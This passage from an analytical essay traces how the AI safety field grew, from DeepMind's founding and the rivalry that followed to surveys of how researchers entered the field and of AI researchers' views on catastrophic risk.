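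DeepMind would have had difficulty finding money elsewhere in 2010. Mallaby told Ferriss that most people thought the idea was "nuts", at a time when AI could not recognise a photo of a cat. The closest Hassabis had come to another real investor was David Gammon, a financier who saw AGI as a search for "God's algorithm". Hassabis also spent a year preparing to talk to Peter Thiel about chess, which he would hardly have done if he had several good offers.

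In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto published a paper on a neural network that recognised common objects with surprising accuracy. They then auctioned themselves to technology companies. Baidu had first offered $12 million, and Google won at $44 million, about twenty times what Thiel had put into DeepMind. DeepMind also bid but soon dropped out. If Thiel had said no in 2010, Hassabis and Legg could probably have found backing within two or three years, or gone to work for one of the bidders. The outreach therefore seems to have brought DeepMind's founding forward by a few years at most, though in those years the company hired many of the best people before its richer competitors were looking.

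It is harder to say how much faster the whole field moved. Hinton's result set off the boom, and it came from a university group with no apparent help from the Summit. Faster chips and larger datasets would have come anyway. But in 2016 a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, about a decade earlier than most researchers had expected. Mallaby estimates that Google spent almost $1 billion a year on DeepMind's research for ten years after buying it. Google might have spent much of that on AI anyway, but perhaps not on a group whose stated aim was AGI.

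Rivalry is the more convincing explanation of how worry about AI could have sped up its development. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they did not trust Google with AGI, and Amodei's group started another company because they did not trust OpenAI's direction. Each group thought it would be more careful than the last, but each added another competitor. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT then pushed Google to rush out its own chatbot. Hassabis now complains of the "most ferocious competitive environment" in history and fears a "race to the bottom", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). In August 2026, Google announced that he would hand over daily control of DeepMind, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

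The founders defend themselves by arguing that careful people should be in charge of something so dangerous. Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction, because the goal was to reduce the harms, not to stop the technology. DeepMind's founders turned down Facebook's offer, which would have paid them more personally than Google's, because Facebook would not accept their two conditions, a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI.

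Those conditions did not last. The board first met in August 2015, at SpaceX. In 2019 Hodson reported, citing a source familiar with the deal, that it gave DeepMind solid legal protection. By 2026 Millicosm's review had judged the plan a complete failure because the board no longer existed and Google was selling military technology to the government.

The companies did more for safety as employers. Legg led research on AGI safety at DeepMind. Paul Christiano, one of the Future of Life Institute's first grantees, ran a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models do what people want. In 2005, someone persuaded by the paperclip story had almost nowhere to apply for a job in AI safety. Ten years later, companies that wanted to build AGI were starting to pay such people well and give them real systems to experiment on.

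A critic can answer that the world would not have needed those teams so soon if the companies had started later. Whether the earlier start was worthwhile depends on what safety researchers would have done with a few more years but no advanced systems to study. Their output in the 2000s, when they had no such systems and no salaries, gives little reason to think they would have used the time well. But a delay would also have given governments and universities more time to prepare, which could have been very valuable even if the researchers had made no progress.

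## What surveys of people in the field say about how they entered

The most detailed evidence on how people entered AI safety comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Other evidence, such as a few well-known careers and MIRI's informal tally of first contacts, cannot show how common each route was. Open Philanthropy was funding recruitment in this area and wanted to know what worked, so it asked 217 people what had led them to work on the long-term future, or to consider doing so, and what had helped them most along the way.

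### How Open Philanthropy chose its respondents

The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to suggest people with especially valuable careers ahead of them. It wanted people who had come to its notice, or begun to look much more promising, since the middle of 2017. Advisers had to be willing to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than see the person permanently barred from the field. Nominees also had to know effective altruism or related ideas well enough not to find the questions strange.

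Of the 242 people invited, 217 (90%) replied. That is a very high response rate for a questionnaire that took perhaps three hours, and the $200 payment presumably helped.

In the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, 61% of respondents had studied at one of 15 leading universities, and 39% held a doctorate or were working towards one (Rose 2021). Eli Rose, who wrote up the results for Open Philanthropy, also sorted respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to do. Many worked on AI, but others worked on biosecurity, philosophical research into priorities or building the effective altruism community, and a large group had not settled on anything. The results on first contact combine all these groups, so answers from people likely to work on biosecurity count as much as those from AI researchers.

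The survey would probably have excluded a professor who took up AI safety after the Puerto Rico conference and had no interest in effective altruism, as well as most people who were already prominent by 2017. It is therefore a poor guide to the closed meetings that reached established researchers, and few of its respondents can have entered the field before 2012.

### How they first heard of the ideas

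Open Philanthropy's survey began with open-ended questions. It asked respondents for an "origin story" of a paragraph or two, and then asked how they first came across effective altruism or "adjacent" ideas. The adjacent ideas were mostly rationality and Bostrom's work on existential risk, and occasionally futurism such as Kurzweil's. Rose read the answers and gave each one up to three labels.

In 79 of the 217 cases (36%), the first contact involved someone the respondent knew. The share was about 10 percentage points lower under Rose's stricter label, which required that person to be central to the experience. Friends and texts were often parts of the same event, so how they rank against each other depends heavily on the labels. For example, if a friend mentioned the Harry Potter novel in passing and the respondent loved it and ended up on LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. No individual's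 name came up more than twice, so a few gifted recruiters cannot account for the result.

If the 217 people were a random sample from a much larger population, the standard error of the 36% would be √(0.364 × 0.636 ÷ 217), or about 3.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 43%. That interval accounts only for random sampling error, and Open Philanthropy's advisers selected respondents by naming people they knew or knew of. An adviser is more likely to know someone who came in through friends than someone who read a book alone with no other enthusiasts nearby, so the true share for the whole field could well be lower than the interval suggests. The 36% could also be too low, because some answers were too vague to label and Rose seems to have counted them as involving nobody, given that the 36% is a share of all 217 people. Surveying a thousand more people chosen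 in the same way would narrow the interval without fixing either problem.

The median respondent first heard of the ideas at age 20, and the median year was 2015. Someone who was 20 in 2015 was about 11 when the first Singularity Summit was held and 17 when the last was, so the Summit's absence from respondents' stories is unsurprising and is almost no evidence of whether it recruited adults at the time. Rose thinks most of the influences the survey recorded date from 2015 to 2018, so the survey is much better suited to judging the influence of *Superintelligence* or Wait But Why.

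About half as many respondents first met the ideas through Wait But Why, a blog written mainly by Tim Urban, as through Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge to give away part of their income. Besides Urban's essay on immortality and extinction, some respondents named his post on choosing a career, which links to the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

Classes accounted for about 4% of first contacts, or roughly nine people. One of the classes was in computer science and the rest were in philosophy. Podcasts accounted for about 2%. Rose was surprised that more people had first met the ideas in a class than through Bostrom's work, which scored very well when respondents said what had helped them most. The most likely explanation is that people tended to reach Bostrom after hearing of the subject somewhere else, and his books and papers then helped them take it seriously.

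### What they credited with helping them

The other questions were about influence in general. Open Philanthropy first asked people to list anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background, and then to pick the four most important. This produced 867 entries, ranging from particular conversations to a supportive family. Slightly under half were clearly connected with effective altruism or related communities.

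The next section gave respondents a fixed list of 34 organisations, written works, groups and forums. They said how much each had helped or hindered them and how they felt about it. Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and the matching negative scores for hindrances. If a respondent ticked several boxes for an item, it averaged the scores. For example, a forum gained (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point from someone who said it had both slightly hindered and helped them. Finally, respondents named the three items that had helped them most.

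Across these measures, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, written works 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. Only one measure allowed a comparison with individuals, such as a friend or mentor. On that measure, organisations received about 40%, individuals 30%, written works 15% and groups 10%.

The first set of figures covers everything that had helped respondents, including a good job, so it does not show that organisations recruited two-thirds of the field. OpenAI, for example, scored well largely because its own employees praised it. Organisations also had far more money and staff than a writer with a blog, and Open Philanthropy did not adjust the scores for size or cost. Even without that adjustment, the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer were each in the top group on several measures, alongside 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the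 Future of Humanity Institute and local and university groups. LessWrong, which the survey treated separately from Yudkowsky's own writing, was in a second group whose rank depended more on the question.

Open Philanthropy's results depended heavily on how it asked the question. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents saw a list of influences, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unprompted. Respondents may have been crediting it for other items on the list that it funded, or being polite, since the survey was not anonymous. Rose advises readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's score. Rose also checked 50 respondents closely and found that about a fifth were inconsistent, leaving an item out of their four most important factors and then ranking it above one they had included.

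Rose classed 10 of the 34 items as belonging to the rationalist community or close to it. On average, respondents more often had negative feelings about these items, or said the items had hindered them, than was the case for the rest. Some rationalist items did not fit this pattern, and several that people criticised still had a strongly positive total. For nearly all the items, negative answers made up less than a tenth of the points. Open Philanthropy had urged respondents to voice even vague criticisms, so politeness alone doesn't explain the low figure, but the respondents were also the people for whom things had worked out.

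### Conferences and newspapers in the answers

Open Philanthropy's published results name 34 items, none of which is a newspaper, a magazine or a public conference on AI. The closest to the Summit is the Centre for Effective Altruism, which got most of its points from EA Global and EAGx. These are effective altruism's own conferences, mainly for people who already know something about the movement. A later question, about what outreach would have been useful, offered ten answers. They included summer programmes, mentors and more online content for young people, but not press coverage or public lectures.

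Respondents could still have mentioned the press unprompted. If someone listed a magazine article among their four main factors, it would have gone into an unsorted category that held 62% of the entries, so no published percentage would show it. But Rose checked the unsorted answers for anything important that the list had missed, and the closest was Wait But Why, which mattered to only a few people. Rose would probably have noticed if the TIME cover or Musk's warnings had been a major influence on many of these respondents.

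A larger survey suggests the same. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 1,912 people said where they had first heard of effective altruism. Of the 167 who chose "Other", about 10% described some other kind of media, such as Wikipedia, a news article, a film or a podcast. That is about 17 people, under 1% of all respondents. More may have first heard of it from a newspaper article and chosen "Book, article, or blog post", the answer given by 9% of respondents.

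So press coverage was probably not a common first contact for people who entered in the later 2010s, or at least not one they remembered. The surveys rely on memory, and a headline about killer robots read at 14 is easy to forget by 25, even if it made a friend's remark about AI at 20 sound less strange. People are much more likely to remember a novel that took them weeks to read, or the friend who talked them into a new career.

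### Effective altruists compared

The EA Survey reaches more people than Open Philanthropy's survey because anyone in the movement can answer it, but its respondents include donors to global health and animal charities as well as people worried about AI. *EA Survey 2022* used much the same question two years later.

| First heard through | Open Philanthropy, 2020 | EA Survey, 2020 | EA Survey, 2022 |
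|---|---|---|---|
| Someone they knew | About 26% (strict) or 36% (broad) | 16.3% | 22.6% |
| 80,000 Hours | No figure | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| A podcast | About 2% | About 7% | No figure |
| A class | About 4% | About 2% | No figure |

Personal contact ranked first in every survey. The other differences between the surveys partly reflect who answered them. Podcasts introduced 15.2% of the people who joined effective altruism in 2020, and 59% of those who gave details about a podcast named Sam Harris's. But Open Philanthropy's advisers were unlikely to have noticed people who had joined so recently. The difference for classes may be due to chance, because the 4% figure is based on so few people.

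Another, more mundane explanation for the high score of 80,000 Hours is that a quarter of the people who took the 2020 EA Survey had followed a link from the charity. When Rethink Priorities left them all out, the share who had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours fell from 12.8% to about 8%. This overcorrects, since people who found the movement through the charity are more likely to follow its links, so the right figure is probably in between.

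Who shares a survey about AI safety can skew its results. AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, shared a survey as widely as it could. In a comment under *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, someone who had worked on the survey guessed from the timing that half the answers came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Those answers would be a poor measure of the importance of online video, because they would mostly reflect who had shared the link.

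### How people have entered since 2020

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey in 2023. The respondents included staff at AI companies and research organisations as well as promising people early in their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports the influences that 329 people named most often when asked for their top four without a list to prompt them. Bergal works on recruitment grants at Coefficient Giving.

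| Influence | Share naming it in their top four |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Singer's writing | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| MATS, the training programme | 2% |

University groups were the most common answer among the 329 respondents. A student there can hear the argument for AI safety, test it on other people and make friends who work in the field, all in one place. Fourteen years after Yudkowsky finished the Sequences, 37 respondents still named his writing, three times as many as named Bostrom's. No newspaper or public AI conference was among the common answers.

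Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy was funding. Bergal uses this to argue that more people should found such programmes, and the figure suggests that deliberate recruitment can change careers. But Bergal warns that some respondents came from the organisations that do the recruiting, and that they knew who was asking. The 60% is therefore probably too high for the field as a whole.

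In the individual stories in Bergal's article, people describe several influences rather than a single decisive one. Bergal chose the stories, so they aren't evidence of what is typical. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, read the Harry Potter novel at 14 and found LessWrong through it. Years later he still thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours and three internships changed his mind. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, read the same novel at school but did not think powerful AI was near until he encountered the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, but when asked what had mattered most, he talked about people, grants and MATS.

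In a survey of first contacts, two of these three would name fan fiction and the third would name a book. Their answers would be accurate, but a funder who concluded from this that it only needed to print more books would miss most of how these people entered the field.

Bergal thinks the route has changed again since 2023. Among people now doing important work on AI safety, more of those who entered before then came through effective altruism, whereas newcomers more often encounter AI safety directly. Adam Kaufman, for example, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club and went from there to MATS and a job at the research group Redwood Research. Bergal's impression fits the growth of student clubs and courses, but it is only one grantmaker's. The 2023 survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation, and no comparable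 survey of later entrants seems to have appeared.

Most of the field is new. *Building the field of AI safety* puts the number of people working full-time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. Even if everyone from 2017 had stayed, they would have made up well under a tenth of the 2025 total. The 2020 survey is therefore good evidence about how early recruits entered a small field, but it is probably misleading about how a student enters now.

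### The people who stayed away

All these surveys leave out people whom a route put off, a problem called survivorship bias. Suppose 100 people would enter the field through friends, blogs and university groups. Then a burst of lurid press coverage brings in 10 others but convinces 15 of the original 100 that the subject is for cranks, so the field gains 95 people instead of 100. If a researcher surveyed all 95, 10 of them (about 11%) would say they entered because of the coverage. That would put the coverage level with Yudkowsky's writing in the 2023 table, and the survey would miss the 15 people it put off.

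Now suppose the coverage had repelled only 5 people. The field would gain 105 people, and the 10 who named the coverage would make up just under 10% of them. It would be hard to tell the two cases apart from survey results, although the coverage reduced the field by five people in one and added five in the other. The share naming the coverage would be slightly higher in the case where it did more damage, because it drove away more people who would have named something else.

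Rose acknowledges that Open Philanthropy's survey mainly covers success stories and would miss anyone who was put off entirely. It might still include people who were only partly put off, and some respondents did complain about rationalist items. If some people disliked that side of the community and stayed, others probably disliked it and left, though the number is unknown. The items may also have drawn more criticism because rationalists tend to be critical, including of each other.

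The EA Survey provides similar tentative evidence. Women and non-binary respondents were less likely than men to say that LessWrong had been important in getting them involved, and more likely to mention personal contacts or local groups. LessWrong may have put some of them off, or they may never have come across it, but neither survey can show which.

To measure a route's effect, researchers would have to start with everyone it had reached. For example, a university could give *Superintelligence* to a randomly chosen half of its new computer science students, then ask both halves five years later what they were working on and what they thought of AI safety. The comparison would include students who found the book silly as well as those it inspired. But it would be slow, and because so few students take up AI safety, it would need a very large intake to detect even a sizeable effect on careers.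 A change in opinions would show up sooner.

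## Whether sensational framing hurt credibility among AI researchers

Established AI researchers were probably the most likely to find sensational coverage off-putting, but surveys of people who entered AI safety would miss them. Other surveys have asked AI researchers in general about the risk from AI, but hardly any asked about the coverage. The evidence of its effect is therefore indirect and comes from surveys of opinion, interviews and one small experiment.

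### The two arguments

The argument that the coverage did harm has four premises, and each would need its own evidence:

1. **AI researchers met the subject mainly through stories about killer robots or immortality.** Someone would have to ask them where they first heard of it.
2. **The stories made them think of it as science fiction.** The best evidence would be an experiment that gave researchers a lurid or a sober version of the same case at random.
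3. **They therefore avoided it, or steered their students away.** Interviews with people who had considered the work and turned it down could show this.
4. **The field lost more people this way than it gained from the publicity.** This needs a count of both groups.

The argument that the coverage helped has three:

1. **It reached donors and students who would not otherwise have heard of the risk.** Surveys of first contact can test this.
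2. **Some of them went on to give money or do research.** Donation records and career histories would show it.
3. **It made the subject easier to raise at work, even among researchers who disliked the stories.** If so, their opinions should have moved soon after bursts of coverage.

The surveys and donors' histories give little evidence that the press brought in recruits or money, so the argument that coverage helped depends mostly on whether it made the subject acceptable to discuss. The 2009 panel at Asilomar offers evidence of both harm and help. Its members wanted to calm the public, which suggests that Ray Kurzweil's publicity embarrassed them, but the same publicity may have helped get them to discuss the long-term future of AI at all.

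Researchers also had an older reason for caution. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an AI safety event that October, attributes academics' dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. Researchers who had learned that lesson would have avoided predictions about superintelligence even without sensational press coverage. If this explanation is right, their reluctance should fade as AI improves, regardless of what newspapers print.

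### Etzioni's survey and the reply to it

The best-known public dispute over what AI researchers believed took place in 2016. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and its news coverage had given a false impression of expert opinion. In March, AAAI, the scientific society for AI, e-mailed a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers with a long record of important work. AAAI gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it.

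Eighty fellows (41%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two rows and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. His article appeared in September under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". BioEdge, a bioethics news site, still alluded to the Terminator films when it reported the finding, with the line "Skynet is not keen on those pesky humans" above the story.

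Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review that one could just as easily combine the first three rows and announce that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. They mainly objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive and then drawn a conclusion about whether it would be dangerous. Russell had taken part in the survey and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted the answer of one of the most prominent people warning about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. They also pointed out that most experts expect the worst effects of climate change to be decades away, and that nobody takes this as a reason to ignore climate change.

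Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the danger of human-level AI. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that it would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's question, but their own evidence was thin, because only 29 of the 100 researchers surveyed had replied. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints the invitation, which told these researchers that the results would go into a forthcoming book called *Superintelligence*. The invitation urged them to answer "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise was futile, but those who found the subject silly still had an obvious reason not to reply.

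The fellows' answers are still useful evidence about timing. In the informal Dartmouth poll of 2006, 41% said human-level AI would never arrive. Ten years later, only 25% of the fellows said the same of superintelligence, which is harder to achieve. The two groups were different, so the drop only weakly suggests that opinion was changing. But most of the fellows who thought superintelligence was possible expected it to be more than 25 years away, and someone who believes that can reasonably leave the problem to the next generation.

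The quarrel was partly personal. In his November response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. So the leading critic and two leading defenders of the argument all disliked the coverage, though they still disagreed about the argument itself.

### Overpopulation on Mars

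Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had made the point about timing in 2015, when he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. People have not yet landed on Mars, so nobody needs to plan for crowding there.

Russell replied that AI companies were spending billions to build machines as capable as people, so a better comparison was planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe on arrival. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser had already written on the World Economic Forum's website in 2014 that making human-level AI safe would probably take several decades of research, so the work had to begin early even if the machines were far off.

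The disagreement is about how far away human-level AI is and how long it will take to make it safe. If human-level AI is 50 years away, Ng can wait 40 years if making it safe takes 10, but only 10 years if it takes 40. Ng's objection would have been strongest if he had argued that early work would be wasted because nobody knew what the eventual machines would look like. The Singularity Institute had nothing to experiment on in the 2000s, which gives that argument some support.

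His remark seems less accurate now in one respect. The academic at the October 2026 event writes that it is now very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do soon.

Ng was rejecting the idea that AI might "turn evil", which happens in films but not in the paperclip example. If someone as well informed as Ng was responding to the film version, the press had probably helped to give researchers a weak argument to reject. But his point about timing would apply equally to the paperclip machine, so more accurate coverage might not have changed his mind.

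### What researchers said in interviews

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, mostly in early 2022, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking what they thought. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used 42 of the transcripts to find the commonest objections. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field had a language model extract the objections and then turned the main ones into nine statements for a survey. They include:

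- human-level AI is too far away to worry about
- future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own
- people can always switch a misbehaving system off
- safety work slows progress and wastes time

Most of the nine statements are objections to the argument, and none mentions films, celebrities or the press. This is some evidence against the claim that coverage was the main obstacle. But Gates had explained the case in person, so the researchers were responding to a careful version of it, and Field was looking for objections to the argument rather than complaints about publicity. People who found the subject too silly to discuss may also have declined to be interviewed.

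Gates did find that presentation mattered. Machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by others in their field to philosophical material. Bostrom's philosophical work would therefore have been at a disadvantage even if newspapers had reported it soberly.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean asked 17 people already in the field about this. Four thought that some advocates had put people off with extreme or odd views. Six wanted the field to communicate better with the wider world, but they differed on the problem, with complaints that it came across as too extreme or too conciliatory. Nine criticised the field's reliance on theoretical arguments.

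Four of McLean's 17 interviewees raised this worry, which shows that some insiders share it but is weak evidence that anyone stayed away. All the interviewees accepted to some degree that the risk was real, and nobody from MIRI, which several of them criticised, was available to respond. The interviews also began the month TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay, so some of the four may have been thinking of that rather than the Summit or the headlines of 2012.

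### Opinion from 2016 to 2026

AI Impacts, run by Katja Grace, has the longest series of surveys. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, and 352 replied, as Slate Star Codex reported. It repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents.

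AI Impacts asked respondents how likely advanced AI was to have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and whether society should give more priority to AI safety research. It also showed some of them a short argument by Russell about machines with badly specified goals and asked how important the problem was.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
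| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wanted more priority for safety research | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Called Russell's problem very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |

The number of researchers who considered AI safety worth working on changed between 2016 and 2023, though the median researcher did not become more pessimistic. Credibility depends more on whether researchers think the problem is worth working on than on how pessimistic they are, because someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance may regard the subject as either a serious field or a waste of money.

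AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey between June and August, before the release of ChatGPT, so neither ChatGPT nor the warnings that followed it can explain the rise in support for safety research from 49% to 69%. Support was almost the same in the next survey, in October 2023, after a year of intense coverage and a widely reported statement about extinction. If alarming coverage had a strong effect on researchers' opinions in either direction, the 2023 results should have differed more. However, AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, and respondents from the added venues could have hidden a change.

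The extinction figures have attracted more criticism than the others. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Critics also suspect that worried people are more likely to reply. Grace answers this well in *FAQ*, pointing out that the invitation did not mention risk and that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else.

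The median of 5% may still not be a considered estimate, because people who have barely thought about a question may choose a small round number that sounds cautious. The median also doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a Harvard event on the subject estimated the risk at 50.5% on average before it started, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. An organiser who judged researchers' opinions by this audience would overestimate how many shared its views.

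For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked, without offering any options, what one thing worried them most. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Hype accounted for 5.1%. O’Donovan and colleagues conclude that the public debate gives existential risk far more prominence than people in AI do.

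O'Donovan and colleagues measured priorities, so their result is compatible with the AI Impacts results. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fake news, which already exists. The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because it counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. All five categories add up to at most 12%, since some answers may fall into more than one. The response rate was also low. The team reports 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses it analysed came from about 4% of the people invited.

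The newest surveys suggest that AI researchers have become more alarmed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a much smaller survey, in which 14 of 25 researchers ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. Neither survey repeats the earlier questions, so they can't extend the trend in the table. Still, a panel of leading researchers wanted to reassure the public in 2009, and it would be very hard to find such a panel now.

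### Disliking the messenger and rejecting the argument

A researcher can find the people and pictures in the news ridiculous and still think the problem is real. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) includes objections to both the messengers and the argument itself. The writer notes that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had not, as far as the writer knew, done substantial work on AI. The writer also quotes Etzioni, who thought people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with autonomy, because a very clever machine need not act on its own.

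A researcher can take AI safety seriously and still object to how the risks are framed. Thomas Dietterich, for example, won a Future of Life Institute grant in 2015 to work on safer AI, but later declined to answer the AI Impacts survey because he thought it framed its questions from the point of view of people who expect doom.

In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. This suggests that it is common for experts to think the subject deserves attention but that other people exaggerate it.

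Some respondents had the popular version of AI risk in mind. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one mentioned AI systems becoming conscious and trying to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another, who had just read a passage about rapid progress, said it smelled of the thinking in Kurzweil's books. Almost twenty years after the first Summit, this researcher still held the Kurzweil connection against the subject. This is the clearest sign of lasting damage in any of these surveys, but it comes from one person, who also had a substantive objection to extending trends into the future.

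Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research, and suggests that cartoonish public discussion is partly to blame. Only 21% of the experts knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that machines with very different goals would all have reason to pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who take a risk seriously are more likely to read about it.

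Field also ran the nearest thing to an experiment on framing among AI experts. Participants rated the nine statements, read one of four passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The passages were:

- a sober explanation of the problem by Russell
- an older warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
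- a news article from Wired that did not mention existential risk, for comparison

Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the differences between the passages were small. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. The vivid scenario did not produce an obvious backlash, which is weak evidence against the worry that alarming material drives experts away.

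However, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Answers on the five-point scale typically had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the difference between two groups' averages would have a standard error of 1.2 × √(2 ÷ 22), or about 0.36 points, and a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after would narrow this somewhat. But Field would probably still not have detected a shift of a third of a point, which would be a lot for five minutes' reading. The passages also differed in author and content, not only in tone, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of sensational writing.

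### The criticism that extinction is a distraction

Some researchers object to talk of extinction because they think it draws attention away from people AI is already harming. This objection is separate from the complaint about science fiction, and less sensational headlines would not resolve it. Howard argued in 2017 that Musk's warnings distracted people from autonomous weapons, predictive policing, unemployment and surveillance. In June 2023, an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. It called stories about existential risk fearmongering and suggested that they suited technology companies, because portraying AI as all-powerful attracts investment and makes regulation look less useful.

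Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he thought the acceptable risk to the whole human species should be lower still. He argued that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be that confident Russell and others were wrong. Price also saw no need to choose between present and future risks, because governments have to deal with both. He co-founded the Cambridge centre for existential risk, so he was defending his own field.

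Howard had already objected to this kind of reasoning. He argued that every innovation carries some tiny chance of an unimagined catastrophe, so nobody could build anything if any such chance were enough to stop work. The objection is good when the probability is close to zero, but it is much weaker if the AI researchers' median of 5% is even roughly right. Price was also asking people to take the risk seriously, not to stop work.

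A more recent version of the criticism is about what researchers themselves pay attention to. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro argue that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics and ignores racism against Black people. They used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers and found that only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap follows from their definitions. They gave each paper a single category and listed discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination could hardly count as safety. The definitions don't as easily explain why only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race at all. This finding shows that safety researchers neglect the subject, but not that warnings about extinction caused the neglect.

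In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI causing a catastrophe and others headlines about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

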